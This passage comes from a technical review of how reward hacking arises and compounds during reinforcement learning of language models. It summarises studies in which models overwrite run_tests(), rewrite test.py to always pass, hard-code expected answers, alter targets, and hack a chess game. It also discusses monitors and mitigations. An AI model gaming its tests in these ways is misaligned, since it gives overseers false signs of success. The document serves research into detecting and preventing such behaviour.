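Prompt instructions against an exploit could also make it grow sooner. In the 1-billion-parameter model, "silver" took off at step 64 without a system message and at step 41 with an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colors. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the steps were 66 and 53. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words more likely despite the "do not". If so, the instruction raised the exploit's initial share, which could be checked by sampling both models before training.

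### SimHack's 325 runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected a much larger set of measurements from 325 GRPO runs, with more than 19 million responses and about 9,000 GPU hours. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. They also tried to predict when exploits would begin without running the training.

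The dataset covers two loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, and the scoring program accepted the model's own version of that function. In the other 20, the program accepted any solution that passed the examples shown in the prompt, so the model could write code that returned the expected answers. A response earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for either solving the problem or using the loophole.

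The classification is stricter than in the arithmetic game. Deng and colleagues count a response that solves the problem as an exploit if it also contains a run_tests() that would pass a wrong solution. The same response would be an honest success under Khalifa and colleagues' two rewards. For the loophole with visible examples, Deng and colleagues count a response as an exploit only if it passes every example and fails every hidden test. They label a flawed but genuine attempt that happens to pass the examples "other".

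SimHack, their simulator, tracks three probabilities for each prompt: correct, exploit and other. At each step, it selects prompts in the order the recipe specifies and draws a number of responses from these probabilities. It then calculates advantages as GRPO does. Finally, it updates the log-odds of the correct and exploit outcomes, measured against "other". Let Δ be the amount by which training has already changed one of these log-odds on one prompt. Without the smoothing that imitates an optimizer's momentum, the update is

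new Δ = Δ + ρ × (A × Δ + b)

ρ follows the learning rate, and A and b depend on the outcomes just sampled and their advantages. The term b lets an exploit on one prompt raise the log-odds of exploits on other prompts. The term A × Δ strengthens or weakens earlier changes. SimHack fits real runs to learn how strongly each behavior on each prompt affects the others. These learned strengths replace the gradient overlaps in the earlier formula for spread between prompts, so no one has to compute gradients.

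Sampling creates feedback, since a higher exploit probability produces more exploits in the next batch. Sampling is also random, so the exploit's onset varies across repeated simulations of the same recipe.

### How accurate the predictions are

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset of exploits in the larger one under eight recipes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of responses were exploits. The recipes differed in learning rate, prompt order and number of responses per prompt. For each recipe, they compared the median onset in 100 simulations with the median in real runs. The average error was 11.3%.

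One of the eight errors, for the recipe with a lower learning rate, is exactly zero. Runs that never reach onset get the last training step as their onset, so its error is probably zero because neither the real nor the simulated runs reached onset. The other seven errors average 12.9%.

They also used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others. The average error was 23.5%, twice SimHack's, even though both sets of runs used the same model, data and settings. A difference between single runs, such as Prime Intellect's 47 and 51 steps, may therefore mean little.

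SimHack's success is more limited than the error suggests. The new recipes used the same pool of problems as the fitted runs and, in the main test, the same loophole. The simulator also requires the starting model's exploit rate on each problem. To measure this for the loophole that overwrites tests, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in total. Because SimHack learns from runs with labeled exploits, it can't predict an exploit that nobody has identified.

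### More responses and different prompt orders

Exploits took over in fewer steps when each prompt had more responses. The recipes used 16, 32 or 64 responses for each of 16 prompts. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare exploit. But a step with 64 responses per prompt uses four times as many samples as a step with 16, so exploits that took over in fewer steps didn't necessarily do so in fewer samples.

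The order of the prompts strongly affected when onset came, even when the prompts themselves were the same. Onset came earlier when training began with the problems the model solved most often than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the difficult problems for later, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with an exploit the model has already found. They used SimHack to choose four other orders, then tested them in real runs. On average, onset took almost twice as many steps (96.6% more) as with the four standard orders. The model also wrote slightly more code that was both correct and exploit-free before onset.

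The loophole with visible examples shows that a behavior's frequency before training can be a misleading guide to how much it will grow. Among responses that passed only the examples, ordinary incorrect solutions were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. The prompts that SimHack ranked as spreading exploits most strongly to other prompts also had shortcut or hard-coded answers. Returning the expected answers works on every problem, while a mistake in one algorithm doesn't help on the next. A plain gradient applied to each prompt separately would have favored the more common incorrect solutions.

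### Why the initial share doesn't determine onset

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher exploit rate before training can take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. In Prime Intellect's table, the rarer words took longer. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Prime Intellect changed the word and kept the model, prompt and recipe the same. Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and recipes, which can change how fast an exploit grows as well as its starting rate.

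Under the natural gradient, an exploit that starts at a 1% share reaches 50% after 4.6 units of time. One that starts at 0.1% needs 6.9 units, but if its growth rate is twice as high, it needs only about 3.5 and reaches 50% first. Rarity has a larger effect under normalized gradients, where the growth rate would have to be more than 3.2 times as high to make up for a starting share ten times lower.

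Prime Intellect's difficulty experiments agree with Deng and colleagues. All five runs used the same prompts and hidden word, so "silver" started at the same share each time, but its onset ranged from 38 to 77 steps. The initial share is useful for ranking exploits within a single recipe, but it doesn't reliably predict the step at which any of them takes over.

### Runs in which exploits stayed rare

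EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking in Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, using its coding problems with 26 kinds of flawed checker. The researchers varied the training settings and the mix of exploits, and in some runs let the model try again after feedback. Unless the prompt asked for exploits, the models learned them very slowly, if at all. In one example run, the gap between the flawed checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even that gap overstates how often the model used exploits, because many of the responses in it were honest but incorrect solutions that a weak test failed to catch.

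EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry exploiting over from one problem to another, as in its fine-tuning experiments. But a smaller Qwen 3 model readily overwrites run_tests() in other reinforcement learning runs. In those runs, overwriting run_tests() works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same few lines of code. EleutherAI's environment has 26 kinds of checker, so each exploit works on only a fraction of the problems, and the model also has to work out from a hint which one applies. Even if the total share of exploits is the same in both environments, each kind of exploit receives much less reinforcement in EleutherAI's.

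*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that exploits of the same run_tests() loophole took over less often and later on easier problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B using GRPO, with normalized advantages and a reference penalty, on three sets of 992 problems. The model initially solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They ran ten seeds per set and counted a run as reward hacking if exploits came to outnumber correct responses. Without a monitor, this happened in all ten runs on the hard set but only six on the easy set, where it also happened about 70 steps later.

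Because an exploit can take off late, the researchers tested whether the other runs just needed more time. They extended the runs on the easy set from 400 steps to 800, and the exploit rates barely changed. This is the best evidence against assuming that every rare exploit will grow if given enough time. It matches the prediction for Case A under a plain or normalized gradient, in which the more common honest successes increase their lead.

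The result also fits the "silver" runs, even though a model that solves 49% of problems is far from finding them easy. At that rate, many groups would contain both correct and incorrect solutions, so honest solutions get a strong training signal, which they would lose on problems that the model always solves. Deng and colleagues' results on prompt order also indicate that the easy problems need to be available throughout training, not only at the start.

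The same researchers compared the usual pass-or-fail reward with a reward for the fraction of tests passed. Partial credit delayed exploits slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model found its first exploit at about the same time under both rewards, and the delay came after that. With partial credit, the average reward in a group was probably higher, so the first 50 exploits received smaller advantages.

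### Estimating exploits that are too rare to count

If developers could measure an exploit's share well below one in a million, they could judge whether a planned run was likely to sample it at all. EleutherAI tested a way to do this with importance sampling, the same kind of reweighting that corrects for stale samples. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a few words that make an exploit more likely, let it finish, and weight each successful exploit by how likely the model was to write those opening words itself:

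estimated share = average of [1 if the response is an exploit, otherwise 0] × p(opening) / q(opening)

Here p is the probability of the opening under the model being studied, and q is its probability under the model that generated the openings. EleutherAI had made this second model by fine-tuning a copy of the first on exploits without any reasoning. When the copy reasoned, it wrote openings that led to exploits but were still fairly likely under the original model.

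They tested the estimates on checkpoints of GPT-OSS-20B from supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, and compared them with the rates from ordinary sampling:

| Checkpoint | Share from ordinary sampling | Estimate from importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 76 | 35% | 140% |

The early estimates were too low by factors of hundreds to about 100,000. For a run with 50,000 responses, the estimate at the first checkpoint would imply that an exploit was almost certain not to appear. The sampled share implies about 15 of them. (That share rests on only two observed exploits, but even one would rule out the estimate for practical purposes.)

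The method failed because it targeted deliberate cheating. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of successful exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. The early exploits looked like accidents that followed ordinary reasoning, so openings about exploiting the checker missed the most likely route to an exploit. Accidental and deliberate exploits earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning could amplify either kind as readily as the other.

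The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first three checkpoints perfectly separated the exploit types that later exceeded 10% from those that didn't, and the trend over the first two separated them with some errors. But there were only 16 cases, and most of those that didn't exceed 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits. EleutherAI acknowledges that separating these cases is much easier than predicting which exploits will emerge in a single reinforcement learning run.

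### The same kind of penalty under two training methods

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one system prompt and penalized it for changing its behavior under another, usually the default with no system message. They tested this penalty in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It was originally meant to keep a behavior from spreading beyond the prompt used in training.

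For Qwen3-4B, these were the exploit rates after training. The last column averages over the other system prompts that they tested:

| Training | Penalty | Exploits under the training prompt | Exploits under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| GRPO | No | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Under supervised fine-tuning, the penalty confined exploits to the training prompt but didn't reduce them there. Under GRPO, it almost eliminated them everywhere, including under the prompt where exploits still earned full reward.

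Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happens because fine-tuning data demonstrate the exploit directly, while reinforcement learning has to sample it first. We would expect this from compounding. A fixed dataset contains the same number of exploits however strongly the penalty discourages them elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a penalty that makes exploits slightly less likely early on also leaves fewer for later updates to reinforce.

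The comparison isn't controlled, though. The fine-tuning data combined demonstrations of several kinds of shortcut, while GRPO used LeetCode problems with the run_tests() loophole. The system prompts, tests for exploits and penalty weights also differed. The direction of the KL divergence differed too, because fine-tuning used responses from the starting model and GRPO used responses from the current one. The researchers didn't match compute either. A fairer test would collect exploits from a GRPO run, fine-tune the starting model on them with the same prompts, and use the same penalty in both cases.

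The ordinary reference penalty, with a weight of 0.05, also reduced exploits under GRPO to zero. The formula for the penalized optimum doesn't predict this, because with a reward of 1 it allows even an exploit that starts at 0.001% to exceed 99.9%. The penalty probably worked by slowing training overall. Accuracy under the training prompt rose only from 38.0% to 40.7%, compared with 45.4% without a penalty and 44.2% with the penalty on the default prompt. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the drop in exploits.

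### Three algorithms with one planted phrase

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared algorithms on models that answer questions about images. They gave a reward of 5 to one exact refusal sentence, 1 to other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 to everything else, with a deduction for long responses. The reward did not depend on whether the question was harmful, so a model could maximize it by answering every question with that refusal sentence.

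In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with GRPO, DAPO (a variant of GRPO with different clipping) and RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A larger model judged which responses were reward hacking. Across models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reward hacking rate was 48% to 53% for GRPO and 67% to 68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the largest. In the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest.

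Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's resistance to its normalization, which weakens extreme rewards. Normalization can also help rare exploits, as in the earlier result, because its effect depends on the size of the reward. If one exploit in a group of eight responses earns 5 and the rest earn −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. If the exploit earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 1 under RLOO and still 2.65 under GRPO. Normalization therefore slows an exploit with a very large reward and speeds up one with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, unless the optimizer cancels the difference.

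The three algorithms trained on the same 500 examples, for the same number of passes and with eight responses per prompt, so they probably used similar compute. Their other settings were mostly the same, except for how they applied clipping and the reference penalty. This is a reasonably fair comparison of on-policy algorithms. The results also include a supervised fine-tuned model, but they can't be used to compare the algorithms with supervised fine-tuning, because all three started from that model and Yao and colleagues had trained it on 18,000 other examples without the planted reward.

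## Fixed-data training followed by reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a model on fixed examples before they apply reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning moves an exploit's share of the model's outputs toward its frequency in the examples, but reinforcement learning can then compound that share. An exploit that appears in one of every hundred examples can therefore become common during reinforcement learning, even if the fine-tuned model rarely uses it.

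The first stage matters most for exploits that the model would otherwise never sample. If an exploit appears in one in ten million responses, a run of 50,000 responses will almost certainly miss it. If fine-tuning raises that rate to 0.1%, the same run would sample the exploit about 50 times even if the rate never rose further, and reinforcement learning can amplify it from early on.

### Contaminated traces in the arithmetic game

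Khalifa and colleagues tested this sequence in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which the model can edit its own test. They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and two learned to exploit the test.

They then added a fine-tuning stage. They collected 15,599 traces (worked solutions with reasoning) from o4-mini and filtered them by whether the test passed. Filtering on outcomes lets exploits through, and these made up about 1.2% of the traces, or roughly 190. The models' exploit rates stayed near zero after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the worst models had exploit rates above 96% in the final evaluation, while others stayed honest through both stages.

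The 96% figure depends on the sampling temperature. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited 96.3% of the held-out problems when it always chose the most likely token, but 85.0% at a temperature of 1. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to exploit from reinforcement learning alone, had almost the same rate in both settings, 60.7% and 60.0%. It probably exploited some problems nearly always and others hardly ever, because if it had a 60% chance of exploiting every problem, always choosing the most likely token should have made the rate much higher.

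When exploits increased rapidly after fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the true reward for solving the original problem fell, so exploits replaced honest solutions that the models had been able to find. In a calculation that treats each prompt separately, a rare exploit shouldn't displace a common honest solution that earns the same reward. The fall therefore suggests that exploits spread from problems the models couldn't solve to ones they could.

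Exploiting also carried over to other programming tasks, though much more weakly. On LeetCode problems, 14% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests were exploits, the highest rate of any model. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B reached 10%. A language model labeled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

### A different exploit after fine-tuning

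The two Qwen2.5 models also learned different exploits. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had trained on o4-mini's traces, rewrote test.py in nearly every exploit so that the check always passed. The 3-billion-parameter model, which had not trained on those traces, never edited the test. It changed the target in solution.py in every exploit, and in about 7% of them it also changed the input numbers.

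One problem gave both models the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. The larger model wrote that an exhaustive search had failed, replaced the test with a line that returns True, and left the expression empty. The smaller model tried a few sums, found one that came to 175, and changed the target to 175. The problem has a valid solution, 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10, which neither model found.

Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning. This is plausible because the traces may have supplied an exploit that the model would not have sampled on its own. But the comparison uses two models of different sizes, so some of the difference may come from the models themselves. The difference also matters for monitoring, because a program that checks only whether test.py has changed would catch nearly all of the larger model's exploits and none of the smaller model's.

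### What the comparison isolates

Comparing direct reinforcement learning with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning shows the effect of the whole fine-tuning stage. The fine-tuning data contained about 190 exploits and more than 15,000 other traces, which also taught the models o4-mini's style of reasoning, the required file format and some arithmetic. Any of these could affect exploitation. For example, a model that often gets the format wrong earns little reward for either honest solutions or exploits. Azarbal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on honest solutions could increase hacking.

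To isolate the effect of the exploits, developers need a third condition in which they remove the 190 exploits from the traces, fine-tune on the rest, and then run the same reinforcement learning. Direct reinforcement learning can't replace this condition because it also omits the honest traces.

Khalifa and colleagues' three sets each have 2,000 examples, with 5%, 10% and 20% exploits. Because the amount of training data is the same, comparing the sets can show how much the proportion of exploits matters. But all three contain exploits, so they can't replace a clean set either.

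If fine-tuning reproduces these proportions and logistic growth follows, exploits should reach a share of one half after 2.9, 2.2 and 1.4 units of time, a difference of up to a factor of two. The final shares should be nearly the same if the runs are long enough. A lasting difference between them would count against this simple account.

### Cutting the seed tenfold

Suppose that developers delete nine tenths of the exploits from a fine-tuning set that still has honest answers to the same kind of prompt. The fine-tuned model's exploit share falls roughly in proportion, from 1% to 0.1%. If reinforcement learning then uses Case B prompts and growth is logistic, exploits reach one half after 6.9 units of time instead of 4.6. The halfway point comes half again as late, and the benefit shrinks as training continues:

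| Units of reinforcement learning | Share if it started at 1% | Share if it started at 0.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.7% | 9.5 |
| 4.6 | 50% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 6.9 | 91% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 95.7% | 1.04 |

Developers who evaluated both models after 2 units would conclude that the cleaning had worked almost perfectly, but after 10 units they would find almost no difference between the models.

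Each further tenfold cut adds 2.3 units until exploits become too rare for the run to sample. Beyond that point, cleaning can prevent growth altogether.

Cleaning helps more under other assumptions. Under a plain gradient, the same cut delays the halfway point by a factor of 9.4 instead of 1.5, and many runs would end before reaching it. In Case A, where honest solutions earn the same reward, the natural gradient preserves the ratio of exploits to honest solutions, so the tenfold cut lasts and exploits end at 0.34% instead of 3.3%. In Case C, where the exploit earns slightly more, cleaning again only delays the exploit, but for longer. Exploits become as common as honest solutions after about 28 units instead of 17.

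A strong reference penalty also preserves the benefit of cleaning the data if the fine-tuned model is the reference. With β = 0.5, exploits can reach 6.9% after ordinary fine-tuning but only 0.7% after fine-tuning on cleaned data. With β = 0.1, the limits are 99.6% and 95.7%, so little of the benefit remains.

Developers can also change the context in which exploits grow. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues added a description of the loophole to the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the loophole almost every time during training, but almost never after the researchers removed the description. The exploit still compounded, but mostly in a context that ordinary users wouldn't create.

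### Documents that describe exploits

Fine-tuning can make a model produce some exploits before reinforcement learning begins, even when the data only describes exploits and doesn't demonstrate any. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models to repeat a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They generated about 70,000 documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, describing three ways to cheat on coding tests. They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models on the documents for two epochs, gave them ordinary instruction tuning, and then trained them with DAPO on programming problems where all three tricks worked.

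The documents taught the models about the exploits, but the models rarely used them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three exploits 25% to 30% of the time, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On coding problems without hints, the trained models cheated at a very low rate, while the original models never did.

During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models reliably learned to cheat in two runs each, but neither GPT-OSS model did. A tiny initial share of cheating was therefore enough for some models but not for others. Honest solutions were probably scarce, because the researchers had removed problems that a stronger model could solve in one try. The GPT-OSS models may have cheated too rarely for training to sample it often, or the behavior may have grown too slowly. They were capable of cheating, since they learned to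 do it when the prompt also described the tricks. Deng and colleagues similarly found that a model's initial exploit rate doesn't reliably predict when exploits will take over.

Another of their experiments fits the delay calculation well. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B with six versions of a system prompt that ranged from asking for hacks to forbidding them. The model learned to hack under all six, earliest when the prompt asked for it and latest when the prompt forbade it. If the prompts mainly changed how often the model hacked at the start, this is what logistic growth predicts. (Prime Intellect's instruction against metal words had the opposite effect on timing, perhaps because it made a related word more likely.)

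An earlier training stage can also remove behaviors that on-policy training would otherwise amplify. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ranks a student model's initial responses by the advantage the teacher assigns them. In one pairing of student and teacher, correct responses tended to get higher advantages. In another, with Qwen3-4B, the pattern reversed, and some rare, pathological responses got very high advantages. Distillation amplified these responses until training collapsed. Masking them let training recover, but a student that had first gone through a warm-up avoided the collapse entirely.

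### Conservative preference training before reinforcement learning

The first stage can also be preference optimization. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that using a high β to keep the model close to its reference before reinforcement learning can make reward hacking worse.

In one experiment, Qwen3-14B was trained with DPO on a general preference dataset, using three values of β. Each resulting model was then trained online against the average score of three small reward models. True performance was measured as accuracy on grade-school math problems.

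| β in DPO | Reported harm | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The paper's explanation is that a high β makes the model's responses less varied, which leads it into areas where the reward models are unreliable and easy to exploit. The measurements don't support this well. Before online training, the three models had nearly identical entropy, about 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative model gained a little during online training. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other two models' responses were, although the paper concludes that conservative training pushes responses away from that data. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, but by only 3% between the last two rows, while the reported harm more than tripled.

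The supporting proof also contradicts the proposition, which is that entropy falls as β rises. The derivation in the appendix gives the opposite result. It also omits a term for the reference policy, and with that term restored, entropy can move in either direction. In Case B, lowering β from a very high value first increases entropy, because exploits and failures become closer to equally common. Entropy falls only after the probability of an exploit exceeds one half.

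The measure of harm is even harder to interpret. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the true reward each by its starting value, subtract the true result from the proxy result, and sum the positive differences over the run. They report that the difference was mostly negative and take this to mean that the proxy overestimated true performance. But by their definition, a negative difference means that the true reward did better relative to its starting value than the proxy did.

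With β = 0.31, the difference fell to about −3 million. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the first measured accuracy was most likely zero. The formula would then divide by a constant of about 0.0000001, included only to prevent division by zero, and a later accuracy of 36% would be enough to give −3 million. If so, the largest drop in the curve reflects a model getting better at math. The measure also can't fairly compare the three models if they had different starting values.

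β affects the online stage as well, since the researchers used it to scale the penalty for moving away from the DPO model. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of offline training. The results have no error bars, and three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The reported perfect rank correlation is weak evidence for a trend.

The experiment didn't count exploits, but the formula for DPO suggests when conservative training could be harmful. If an exploit starts at 1% and wins 40% of its comparisons in the preference data, the optimal DPO model produces it 0.27% of the time with β = 0.31 and 0.84% of the time with the more conservative β = 2.38. The conservative model therefore leaves more of the exploit for reinforcement learning to amplify. If the exploit instead wins 60% of its comparisons, the shares are 3.6% and 1.2%, and the conservative model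 is the safer starting point. Sampling each DPO model before online training would show which case applies to a given exploit.

### When a reinforced model writes the training data

Reinforcement learning can also come before fixed-data training. Developers often fine-tune new models on responses from earlier ones. If reinforcement learning has made an exploit common in the earlier model, the new model can learn it from those responses without being rewarded for it.

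OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI later traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

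The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than others to the same problem. As the words became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training, their frequency without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI also describes a loop in which the reward makes the words more common in the model's samples, some of those samples become fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning makes the words more common again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin".

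The words became more common again in GPT-5.5, even though that model never launched with the Nerdy personality. We would expect this if the fine-tuning data carried the habit over. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the same reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it doesn't report an experiment that changes only one of the two. The loop is therefore a real possibility, but we can't tell how much it contributed.

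This kind of reuse can compound an exploit across generations of models, even though each fine-tuning dataset is fixed. Suppose 4.6 units of reinforcement learning on Case B prompts raise an exploit's rate from 0.1% to 9.1%. Developers then fine-tune a new model on an unfiltered sample of the resulting model's responses until its exploit rate is also 9.1%. Another 4.6 units of reinforcement learning raise the new model's rate to 91%, the same rate that a single run of 9.2 units would have reached from 0.1%.

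Deleting 90% of the exploits between generations would still leave the second model with an exploit rate of about 50% by the end. Developers would have to delete about 99% of them to stop the exploit's odds from growing.

Even deleting every visible exploit from the training data may not be enough. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output on an unrelated subject. The researchers made Qwen3.6-27B cheat at chess by adding a vector to its internal activations. It won 90.6% of its games against an engine it could beat only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board. They then had this teacher continue lists of numbers, kept 100,000 answers that contained only numbers and separators, and trained three copies of the original model on them.

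The students tried to hack in 58.3% of their chess games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of an unmodified teacher, or of teachers with random vectors added, hacked in at most 7.3% of games. Therefore, neither training on number lists nor arbitrarily modifying the teacher can explain the increase by itself. Each student's rate comes from only 64 games, but all three reached at least 50%.

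This setup made the trait easier to transfer than ordinary reuse of text would, because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which carry much more information than the tokens it wrote. When Dubiński and colleagues planted a different behavior, answering in French after a female name, a student trained on written tokens alone needed a dataset 50 times larger and reached 17.0% at its best checkpoint, compared with an average of 23.5% for students trained on probabilities. In their letter-counting experiment, nothing transferred when the teacher and student came from different base models.

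The chess teacher also got its habit from an added vector, not from reinforcement learning, so it is untested whether a reinforced exploit would transfer the same way. A developer could check by taking a model that overwrites its tests, collecting its answers on subjects other than code, and training a copy of the original model on those answers. Even a small rise in the copy's exploit rate could matter if reinforcement learning came next.
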